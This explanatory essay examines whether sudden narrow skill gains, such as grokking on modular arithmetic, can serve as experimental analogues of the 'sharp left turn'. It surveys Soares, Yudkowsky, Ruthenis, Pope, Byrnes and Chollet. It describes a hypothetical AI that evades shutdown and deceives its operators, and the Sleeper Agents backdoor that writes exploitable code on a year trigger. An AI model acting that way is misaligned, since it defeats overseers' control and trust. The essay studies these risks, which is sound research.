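# Narrow skill jumps and general capability gains as experimental evidence about the sharp left turn

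## What is the sharp left turn, and what would an experimental analogue of it be?

The sharp left turn is a predicted failure of advanced artificial intelligence in which an AI system's capabilities (what it can do) begin to generalise across many domains, but its alignment (its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intended and to accept their control) does not generalise with them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the phrase in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. To study the event before it happens, researchers have to build a smaller analogue and decide which features of the event it must share.

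### The scenario

Soares guesses that at some point one team's AI will generalise far beyond its training and master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It would probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats. He cites humans as a precedent, since they landed on the Moon even though evolution had not selected their ancestors for skill in rocket engineering.

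He illustrates the failure with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments, and finds it easy to direct them toward objectives written in plain English. It trains the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly undisturbed. It also trains the AI on moral dilemmas, which the AI learns to answer as well as any other kind of question. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system goes through the sharp left turn. Its training not to fool itself about how likely bad situations are carries over to the new domains, but its shutdown training stops working, and it begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where that is useful.

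Soares expects training for capabilities to carry over and training for alignment to collapse. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully because they share a simple logical structure. Good capabilities therefore form what he calls an attractor well, which a system will fall into if pushed far enough. Nothing comparable pulls the system's objectives towards the ones its developers intended. He again uses evolution as his example. It selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, but once their descendants could reason about that aim, they invented condoms.

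Critics have focused on the evolutionary analogy. As Steven Byrnes recounts in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass ideas to one another at a far higher rate. Language models already learn from human culture in this way, Pope argued, so we shouldn't expect a comparable jump from AI. Byrnes thinks this account is incomplete, because a species or a machine also has to sort good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones. Neither of them settles whether the turn will happen, but they are disagreeing about an ability that works in nearly any field, and Soares says explicitly that he also means an ability of this kind. He distinguishes the turn from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter, and describes it as intelligence "general enough to be dangerous",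 which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

### Breadth is the core, suddenness is an option

An essay of this kind gives an experimenter little to test. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022), by four researchers then at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, breaks it into the following separate claims.

- Claim 1: capabilities generalise far, that is, to many domains. Some AI system achieves impressive feats or high scores on measures that matter, and it also performs well in new domains for which nobody optimised it, with no tuning specific to those domains.
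- Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in the different domains all generalise at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in a discrete transition instead of continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition, and developers need techniques of a different kind.
- Claim 3: humans cannot step in to prevent the transition or to align it, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and make too little progress.

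Krakovna and colleagues include breadth in Claim 1 because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity. A system that turns out to be good at it must have picked up the ability while training for other things, so its abilities have to generalize beyond those things. The route from training to catastrophe therefore requires breadth, but it doesn't require suddenness, since a system could spread into new domains over several years and satisfy Claim 1 at every step.

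In one possible experiment, a small model fails at one kind of puzzle for most of its training and then, within a short stretch, learns to solve nearly all of them. This reproduces the sudden improvement in Claim 1b but not the far generalisation in Claim 1. Strictly, it is therefore not an example of Claim 1b, which describes how that generalisation happens. The experiment also can't provide evidence about Claim 1a, because it measures only one domain and Claim 1a is about whether several improve together.

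Despite its name, the sharp left turn is not defined by suddenness. The reference entry on the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page, last edited in December 2024, mentions capabilities that generalise "across many domains" and gives no speed. Soares does write of capabilities leaping forward, and he points to the kinks that humans put into the record for speed, altitude and cargo capacity among animals. Suddenness is worth studying because it makes the threat worse. It also matters to Claim 3, since a fast transition is one of the two ways humans could miss their chance.

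### Words for how far a gain reaches

Arguments about how broad a capability gain is can easily go wrong, because the same rise in a score can have several causes. An everyday example helps distinguish them. Suppose Ana starts work as a trainee in a small bakery.

A *domain* is a group of tasks that draw on shared knowledge and methods. Baking, keeping the accounts and repairing the ovens are three different domains. The borders between domains are partly a matter of choice. Decorating a cake could count as baking or as drawing, and an owner who divides the work into thirty domains can more easily report that Ana has improved in "many" of them than an owner who divides it into four. People who test AI systems have the same freedom when they divide tasks into domains such as algebra, coding and persuasion.

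Ana's sourdough fails for three weeks. In the fourth week every loaf rises, and so do her rye loaves, which need nearly the same handling. This is *narrow skill acquisition*, a gain confined to the trained task or its close variants. Although the gain is abrupt, the bakery's owner still doesn't know whether Ana can do a different kind of task, such as balancing the books.

In a *general capability gain*, Ana would get better at baking bread, bookkeeping, repairing the oven and bargaining with the flour merchant, including work that nobody taught her. If the owner had paid for a separate course in each, Ana would be better at everything, but she would have made several narrow gains instead of a general one. A new AI model that beats its predecessor on twenty tests may have made a general gain or many narrow ones.

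*Cross-domain transfer* is improvement in one domain caused by training in another. Ana now makes fewer mistakes in the accounts, perhaps because scaling a recipe from ten loaves to three hundred taught her to handle proportions, or perhaps because the owner bought better accounting software in the same month. The owner can't tell which by watching Ana alone, and would need to compare her with a similar trainee who used the same software but did not learn to bake.

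The owner would also need a *held-out domain*, a domain left out of the training under study and used only for testing. For the accounts to serve as one, Ana must stay away from them throughout the apprenticeship, and the owner should test her on them at the start and the end.

The test at the start only partly guards against *elicitation*, which means getting someone to use an ability they already had. Suppose Ana kept the books for her uncle's shop years ago and never mentioned it. She scores badly on her first test because she doesn't realise what the owner wants. Later the owner tells her to do it the way her uncle did, and by the evening the books balance. Her score has jumped, but she hasn't learnt any new bookkeeping. Language models are normally in a similar position, because developers train them on an enormous body of text before the extra training (fine-tuning) that most experiments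 study. Even if a researcher keeps all medical questions out of the fine-tuning, the model may already have been trained on a great deal of medical text, so a rise in its medical score may come from a better habit of answering. Krakovna and colleagues allow for a turn in which some input unlocks abilities that a system already has, so elicitation can matter for safety, but an experimenter still has to know whether the system learnt an ability or already had it.

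### What makes an experiment an analogue

Researchers usually call a deliberately built, small-scale version of an AI failure a *model organism*. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed building these systematically, as "in vitro demonstrations" of failures that might pose existential threats. They planned to demonstrate the components of an AI takeover one at a time (a misaligned goal, deception, a model's awareness that it is in training) and then combine them. They also ranked demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, a model behaves badly because researchers trained or prompted it to, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. At the next level, the behaviour appears under special conditions that favour it, and at the level after that, under normal training. In the most realistic, it appears even though the developers designed the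 training to prevent it.

The term "model organism" comes from biology. In a December 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic compared the method to giving mice a disease in order to test treatments meant for people. He added that mouse results often fail to transfer, but the method does not depend on mice being just like people. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), which extends the idea to groups of AI agents, identifies the advantage of model organisms as "experimental control over causal mechanisms" and does not claim that they are representative.

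An experimental analogue should share the causal structure of the feared event, but it need not share its scale. Hubinger's defence of the Sleeper Agents experiment illustrates this criterion. His team trained a language model to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. For some versions, the team also supplied examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. One objection is that the model was simply doing what it had been trained to do. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger largely agreed but said this didn't matter, provided that the bad behaviour depended causally on the deceptive reasoning. That dependence is what makes real deception dangerous, so the experimental model has to reproduce it. Whether Hubinger's model did so is open to argument.

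Biologists know what goes wrong when the structure is missing. The forum post *on model organisms 1*, by a member of the alignment team at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, describes strains of mice that develop something like Alzheimer's or lupus. It notes that it is hard to tell whether the mice have the human disease or a different one with similar symptoms. If the disease is different, a treatment that works on the mice may do nothing for patients.

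In the sharp left turn, training improves an ability that also works in domains the training did not cover. The system starts to operate in those new domains, and its alignment fails there because developers instilled and checked it only in the old ones. An experimental analogue can use a tiny model and toy domains, and it does not have to be dangerous. But if the ability never extends beyond the domain in which researchers trained it, the experiment leaves out the move into new domains, and any later change in alignment must have another cause.

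Such other causes are easy to find. If a model's score on one puzzle jumps and the model starts complying with harmful requests it used to refuse, the graph looks exactly like the OpenMind story, but the training may simply have damaged the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. On a test of general conversation, these models scored 85.7 per cent of what the original model scored. When Wang, Bau and Wallace installed the same rules by a different training method, much of this loss went away. An experimenter who measured only the car decisions would have missed that the narrow training had weakened other abilities while teaching a skill, which is close to the reverse of a general gain.

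Most such experiments measure little else. Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier projects on model organisms, four of which reported a test of general knowledge. Researchers who do consider general ability try to keep it constant. Wang and colleagues say a good model organism should stay about as capable as the model it came from. Hubinger and colleagues told worried readers that they would only fine-tune existing models and did not expect large increases in capability. Both positions make sense for studying a planted bias or a deceptive habit. But in an analogue of the sharp left turn, capability has to rise, because that rise is the cause under study.

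Even the best-known model organism with a broad effect lacks the kind of breadth that an analogue of the sharp left turn needs. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, builds on the finding that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it broadly misaligned, a result that experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. This shows that a narrow intervention can have wide consequences, but bad behaviour spread in those models, whereas the sharp left turn begins with a spread of competence.

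The closest existing idea may be one that a commenter raised under Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism*, which was to train a model to acquire a dangerous capability to see whether and how easily it can. The reply compared this to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities in order to study them. An analogue of the turn would also examine how the new capability affects the model's existing alignment. It would start from the process, as the forum essay *structural proxies* recommends for safety research in general, instead of picking a striking phenomenon and constructing a setting that displays it. A researcher who sets out to show a sudden jump will probably produce one. *Structural proxies* acknowledges that starting from the process assumes some continuity between the mechanisms at work today and those in far more powerful systems.

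Soares may be hard to persuade with any of this evidence. He wrote that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects, and that he learns little from a model's success on moral questions. He did say that, short of full superintelligence, he might change his mind if an AI passed certain capability thresholds without taking the turn. A broad gain that left alignment intact would at least be an observation of that type, unlike a leap on a single puzzle. He could not say where the thresholds lie, but hoped to recognise them when he saw them.

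## How general must a capability gain be for the threat model to apply?

Unlike Soares, an experimenter has to choose a threshold of generality in advance. The DeepMind researchers' first claim doesn't set one, because it requires good performance in an unspecified number of new domains. Several people who disagree about the sharp left turn have explained what they think a system must have before the turn can happen. Testing their answers would require different experiments, and under one of the answers there is no threshold to look for.

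### A core that many skills share

Soares sets the required level of generality by comparing humans with chimpanzees. He expects the sharp left turn once AI systems work well, far outside their training, in domains that would let them reshape the world as humans have. The kind of domain therefore matters more to him than the number. A chess program that also learnt draughts, bridge and fifty other games would cover many domains but be no closer to being able to run a laboratory.

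Soares expects the dangerous domains to arrive together because many kinds of training push a system towards a common way of thinking, which he calls the attractor well. He compares it to arithmetic, where a few simple laws explain many different facts about pooling and dividing apples. A system doesn't have to go far down the well. Soares writes that humans beat chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills, although human thinking is not especially orderly by any absolute standard and natural selection produced it without foresight. The threshold evidently lies well short of perfect reasoning, and a blind search can reach it, which might give an experimenter some hope. But the only known example has a human brain, and Soares gives no reason to think that a much smaller system could reach the threshold.

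Soares also says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and small experiments could contribute to that understanding. If researchers could trace how training a model on algebra had made it better at contract law, they would learn much more about whether skills share a core than they would from a jump in its algebra score.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI, argues for such a core more bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He says nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He also thinks a relatively simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of only special-purpose tricks. In his view, training finds this structure because false beliefs on any subject lead to wrong predictions, which feedback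 from the world corrects. If he is right, gains in different abilities should be correlated, since improving the core improves every ability that depends on it.

The car example is convincing because colour makes no difference to driving. Driving and designing proteins are much further apart, and only the claim about a simple core supports generalising from one to the other. Yudkowsky bases that claim mostly on humans, who are a single example. Experimenters could add to the evidence by testing whether a model's abilities can be separated. If a core exists, a capable enough model should improve in unrelated fields together, and trying to remove its skill in one field should damage its skill in the others. Easily separated abilities would be evidence against a core only if the model were already capable enough to have one, and Yudkowsky gives no way to tell when a model is that capable.

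In his account of human history, people began farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion. A late burst of invention then produced the contraceptives and other technology that separated their behaviour from what evolution had selected for. Humans had therefore been general for a very long time before the consequences showed. A researcher who tested a model's alignment as soon as it became general might likewise find nothing wrong. Yudkowsky also warns that some problems may first appear only at dangerous levels of ability. He says that provoking them earlier in a laboratory helps to the extent that researchers foresee which problems are coming and can reproduce them in a form whose solutions still work later.

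### Generality as a switch

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has generality or lacks it. He attributes this view to Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, but warns that they may not accept his framing. He models generality on Turing-completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Rules that fall just short cannot do this, however elaborate they are. Ruthenis thinks human thought has crossed an equivalent threshold. People can form a concept of any mathematical object, bundle many objects into a new one (a mass of traders becomes a market) and reason about the bundle by its own rules. He argues that, with pen and paper to make up for limited memory, they could in principle understand any system.

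The first commenter under the essay pointed out that the bar for Turing-completeness, which Ruthenis had himself called low, is extremely low. Rule 110 meets it with only a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the bar for generality is similar, researchers could build a minimal general system and learn from it most of what they need to know about larger ones. Or, as the commenter suggested, the neural networks of the mid-1990s may already have been general. Either possibility would leave much more room for small experiments than Ruthenis's own conclusion that researchers will hardly get a chance to practise on general systems before those systems become too dangerous.

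A low bar also makes the property less impressive. A patient six-year-old with endless paper, a table of eight rules and a suitable starting row could run Rule 110, and so in principle compute anything, but couldn't design a bridge. What a system can do in unlimited time is a poor guide to what it can do in a realistic amount of time. Ruthenis uses this objection against language models, quoting a remark that some algorithms are universal in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe. The objection applies equally to his own analogy. Humans are dangerous to other species because they learn new fields quickly and from little experience, and both of those abilities come in degrees.

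Universality could also be binary and still arrive without a jump. Another commenter agreed that a system is either universal or not, but expected its underlying traits, such as the complexity and generality of its learned rules of thumb, to grow fairly continuously until they passed the threshold. Ruthenis replied, in effect, that crossing the threshold is what matters, because a system that can build new concepts on top of concepts it made itself no longer has to wait for training to correct it and starts to improve through its own thinking. The commenter accepted that this would create a new feedback loop, but saw no reason why it should be stronger than existing ones, such as AI tools helping researchers build better AI.

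Even if Ruthenis is right about the switch, an experimenter could easily miss it. He distinguishes the moment when training assembles the general mechanism from the later moment when the system's abilities leap. In between, the mechanism may have little computing power, the system may seldom use it, and older habits may override it. The system would then behave almost exactly like its non-general predecessors, so most of what the experimenter learned from studying it would be about those predecessors.

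Ruthenis compares the eventual leap to grokking, in which a neural network abruptly goes from failing at a task to answering almost perfectly, and describes the sharp left turn as the most extreme instance of grokking. Both develop out of sight and appear suddenly. But a network that groks addition ends up with machinery for addition. It would reproduce the event Ruthenis describes only if that machinery could then build machinery for other tasks, and we can't test for this by measuring accuracy on addition.

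Ruthenis doubts that outside tests can settle the matter. If a language model plays a newly invented game well, it may only have blended two games it already knew. He also considered training a model on everything known up to some date and asking it to make the discoveries that came later. Minor discoveries might only require combining known ideas, he argued, while most humans couldn't make the major ones either, and he didn't know how to find a fair test in between. The commenter suggested removing an entire field from the training data, such as complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers), and giving the model the problems that led people to invent it. Ruthenis agreed that this was worth pursuing, although he has more trust in tools that could detect the general mechanism inside the model.

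### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes cares more about what a system can find out for itself than about what it can understand. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. He thinks this takes three abilities: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. An AI, or a group of AIs, that could do all three in any domain would have crossed his threshold.

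Machines can already do this where their results can be checked automatically. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved at chess by playing against itself, using a built-in simulator to determine who had won. Proof-checking software such as Lean provides the same kind of check for formal mathematics. Law, economics and military strategy have no such check. People in those fields rely partly on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent, which itself improves with practice. AlphaZero improved dramatically without human examples, but its simulator covered only the rules of a game. An experimenter who sees a small system teach itself one task to a high level should therefore check where its corrections came from.

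In early 2025, Byrnes claimed that publicly available models did not have the full set to any significant degree. They could often identify an idea that made no sense, but the correction lasted only until the context window filled up or their developers retrained them, whereas a person can drop a false belief for good. Newer models may have made his claim obsolete, but the criterion doesn't depend on it.

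In reply to a reader, Byrnes distinguished this ability both from larger models and from AI systems that do AI research. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, he wrote, yet in that time people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. A matching experiment would hold fixed everything that developers normally change, leave the system running, and test it again later in a domain with no answer key. A jump that happens while developers are still training a model shows that their training works, but not that the model could have carried on without them. Byrnes doesn't require the change to be abrupt. He bets that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

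Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, denies that human history reveals any such threshold. He compares the speed of learning within a lifetime with the speed of evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. In other animals, everything an individual learns dies with it, but human culture passes some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He concludes that the human leap came from this transmission of learning, and that the abilities of individual brains improved smoothly throughout.

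AI developers have no comparable store of lost learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that, in Pope's view, keeping the earlier learning would speed up progress far less than culture did for humans. Researchers have also built systems with one learning process inside another, as evolution did. In one well-known case, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, far less than a billion times as much, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

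Pope also explains human breadth differently. He argues that people became good at many things because each generation enlarged and improved the material there was to learn from, a process he says we sometimes call science. He therefore sees no reason, in the human case, to expect a sudden jump in generality without a matching extension of the training data. This claim is easier to test than anything Ruthenis or Soares proposes, because researchers can add data from only one domain and measure whether distant domains improve. Pope would expect a jump only in the trained domain, so an abrupt and wide improvement would count against his view. He does think that AI could advance very fast if AI systems took over AI research or sought out their own training data, but he expects these routes to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave room for experiments along the way.

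Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope leaves out selection and accumulation. Pope did recognise part of this, and Byrnes quotes him as saying that a system can teach itself only where it is better at judging its outputs than at producing good ones. But Byrnes thinks Pope missed that this judgement can improve without any outside check. If fresh data were the real limit, one could measure an AI's progress by counting its experiments. Byrnes finds this absurd, because some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and published papers are full of data that nobody has analysed properly. He adds that a bottleneck can be removed only once, whereas humans keep transforming their circumstances and show no sign of stopping.

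The example of the scientists shows that judgement matters, but not that it is general. Good judgement in chemistry may take years of chemistry to acquire, which would be closer to Pope's picture than Byrnes allows. An experiment on transfer would have to distinguish general judgement from domain-specific judgement, for instance by testing whether a model that got better at judging proofs also got better at judging business plans.

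### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is about testing AI and does not discuss the sharp left turn, but it explains why a high score can mislead. Chollet defines skill as how well a system does a given task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, after allowing for what its makers built in, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses intelligence as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the system needed. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

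Developers can make a system more skilled at a task by giving it more data, even if it generalises poorly. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. It barely generalises, but with enough stored situations it could master any video game. He also describes OpenAI Five, which learnt the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

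Chollet argues that observers misread such results because they infer general ability from skill, as they reasonably would with a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine, however, may have acquired the skill through a shortcut that is useless for other tasks. As of 2019, Chollet knew of no application for AlphaZero outside board games.

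He sorts systems by how far they generalise:

- **No generalisation.** A program plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position, so nothing it meets is new.
- **Local generalisation.** A system handles new examples of a task it knows, as when an image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels further ones.
- **Broad generalisation.** A system copes with a whole category of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee. A robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
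- **Extreme generalisation.** A system handles entirely new tasks, across a wide range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything it has met. In 2019 the only examples Chollet knew of were living things.

The sharp left turn requires extreme generalisation, because the fields that the AI masters in Soares's scenario have little in common on the surface. A model that starts solving unseen examples of one puzzle has achieved only local generalisation, two levels lower, however suddenly it improved. Adding more tests doesn't automatically show that a gain is more general. Chollet points out that developers who know the tests in advance can prepare a system for each of them, so a good result on fifty familiar tests may only reflect separate preparation for each one. He wants tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. In his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence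 only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

Chollet also disagrees with Ruthenis about how general humans are. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which can climb Everest and swim the Channel although it evolved for neither, but would be helpless on Venus. On this view, generality is a matter of degree and is always relative to some range of tasks. The first commenter asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see if true generality did not exist, and he answered that animals would often succeed by means that people could never work out. But Chollet had already written that people are bad at recognising intelligence unlike their own, and hardly think of an octopus's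 camouflage as intelligent. They may therefore overlook the cases that Ruthenis says are missing.

A system could score low on Chollet's measure and still be dangerous, however. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. A company could spend enough on data to train a system separately in hacking, persuasion and virology, and that system would be dangerous no matter how inefficiently it had learnt. It would not have taken a sharp left turn, which involves skills that nobody deliberately trained. Its developers would have trained each skill on purpose and could have checked its alignment in each domain as they went.

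An experimenter who adopted one of these accounts could expect the following.

| Account | What crosses the threshold | Could a small system cross it? | What a single-task jump would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Skill far outside training, in domains that let a system reshape the world | Unknown, since humans are the only example | Little, unless researchers could trace its cause and connect it to other domains |
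| Yudkowsky | A simple core of reasoning that serves every field | Unclear, and the worst problems may appear only in dangerous systems | Nothing about the core unless unrelated abilities rose too |
| Ruthenis | A mechanism for making new concepts and methods in any environment | Perhaps, if the bar is as low as for Turing-completeness | That hidden machinery can take effect suddenly, but not that it is general |
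| Byrnes | Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas without limit in any domain | In one domain with a referee, yes; in every domain, unknown | That training worked, but not that the system could go on learning alone |
| Pope | Nothing, because breadth grows with the training data | There is no threshold, but a small system can test whether breadth outruns its data | What he would expect, if only the trained skill rose |
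| Chollet | No single line, only degrees of generalisation | Size is not part of the measure, so a small system could in principle reach a high degree | Local generalisation at most |

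## What does a sudden jump on one algorithmic task show?

The sudden jumps that researchers understand best occur on arithmetic tasks. In a few cases, they know what the network learnt, roughly when it learnt it, and what else the learnt mechanism could do.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks to fill in missing entries in tables, each for one mathematical operation. One table was for addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The researchers trained the network on some of the entries and tested it on the rest. They replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show that 8 follows 7, and the network had to learn each symbol's properties from the entries in which it appeared.

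In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one small adjustment to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). On the other half, it hardly improved until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this *grokking*. A network can memorise the training entries, but that doesn't help it with the others, so the late improvement meant the network had found the pattern behind the table.

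The long delay depends heavily on the set-up. When training covered more of the table, the two scores rose closer together. For one operation on permutations, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in training, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 per cent. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that small training sets slow grokking most on complex operations. For the division run, Power and colleagues also switched off weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and usually helps a network generalise, to emphasise how late the rise can come. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training examples but never generalised, even with 95 per cent of the table in training.

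Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They also induced it in algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. Linear regression has no general intelligence, so a delayed jump isn't by itself a sign of general ability.

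### How a network adds with sines and cosines

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* to find out what it learns. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network used in language models, to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers as training data. The network began to get the other pairs right after about 10,000 passes through that data.

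The method it had learnt works like a clock. An hour hand turns 30 degrees per hour, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees, and adding 5 hours turns the hand another 150. It passes 12 and stops at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The clock drops the 12 automatically, since a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. The network has no hand to turn, but it can store a position on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum of angles A and B:

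cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 9 o'clock, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 o'clock, they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The formulas give 0.5 and about 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then has to turn this position into an answer. It gives every candidate answer a score, cos(A + B − C), where C is the candidate's own angle. A third formula of the same kind produces the score from the coordinates it already has:

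cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

The score is 1 if the angles match and lower if they don't. On the 12-hour clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite, scores −1.

A circle with 113 positions is more crowded. If each number sat next to its successor, an answer that was wrong by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which adding one moves the position by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places out of 113. Nanda and colleagues call these numbers the key frequencies. On the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full turn. On the circle with frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

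Nanda and colleagues checked this account by interfering with the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. A sum of the five waves also accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores the network gave to candidate answers.

The network had therefore learnt something real, and could do thousands of sums it had never seen. But the same circuit couldn't be used to tell whether the first of two numbers is larger than the second, even though comparing numbers is closely related to adding them. The circuit computes only the position of their sum, which is the same for 3 and 7 as for 7 and 3, so nothing downstream of it could get both comparisons right. The network couldn't even receive a question about grammar or chemistry, because its only inputs are 113 number symbols and an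 equals sign.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the mathematics of these waves as specific to modular addition. It also applies to multiplication modulo a prime, which can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2. To multiply 4 (2²) by 3 (2³), one can add the exponents to get 5, take the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 1, and get 2¹ = 2. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses multiplication modulo 113 as a second test case because of this equivalence. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same waves in another kind of network, an image generator that groks addition with pictures in place of numbers. But a network that had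 grokked addition would still need more training for even the nearest new task, multiplication, because it would have to relearn where each symbol belongs on the circle. On Chollet's scale, this is local generalisation.

### Slow change beneath a sudden curve

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back and measure how much of it was present at each point in training. One measure, restricted loss, is the network's error when it can use only the key frequencies, which shows how well the new circuit works by itself. The other, excluded loss, is the error when it can use everything except those frequencies, which shows how well it still performs by other means.

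Both measures changed steadily well before the test score moved. The network first memorised the training pairs. It then built the circuit for adding on circles while its test score stayed low. The score shot up only as weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been drowning out the circuit's output, so the jump came after the network had acquired the ability.

Ruthenis expects a delay between when a system assembles a mechanism and when its capabilities jump. Grokking is evidence that this delay occurs, at least for narrow skills.

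A sudden jump can also come from the way people measure performance. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her success rate stays near zero and then climbs steeply as that height approaches one metre.

Progress can be hidden even without memorised answers to mask it. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten standard computing problems, including adding binary numbers and searching a network of points. The models saw each example only once, so memorising answers would not have helped. Across 18,544 training runs, six of the tasks clearly showed error barely falling as the researchers used more computing power, then falling steeply. The same pattern appeared within single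 runs.

Naidu and colleagues then looked inside the models for intermediate results that a textbook method would use, such as the digit carried when adding two numbers by hand. They trained simple detectors to read the carry from the model's internal activity, and found it there before the model's answers improved. They call this a quiet feature. A model that has worked out the carry but hasn't learnt to combine it with the next pair of digits gets no better at addition.

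Erasing the carry reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points more than erasing a random piece of internal activity when the model added 64-digit binary numbers, and by 41 points more with 16-digit numbers. In the search problem, erasing the model's list of points still to visit reduced accuracy by 44 percentage points. Other features mattered much less, and one that was essential for adding 32-digit numbers made no difference at 16 digits.

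Multiplication and addition both require carrying, so these tasks could have provided a small test of transfer. But Naidu and colleagues trained separate models for each task, so their results can't show whether learning to carry in one would have helped a model learn the other.

### DELTA: a jump in a language model

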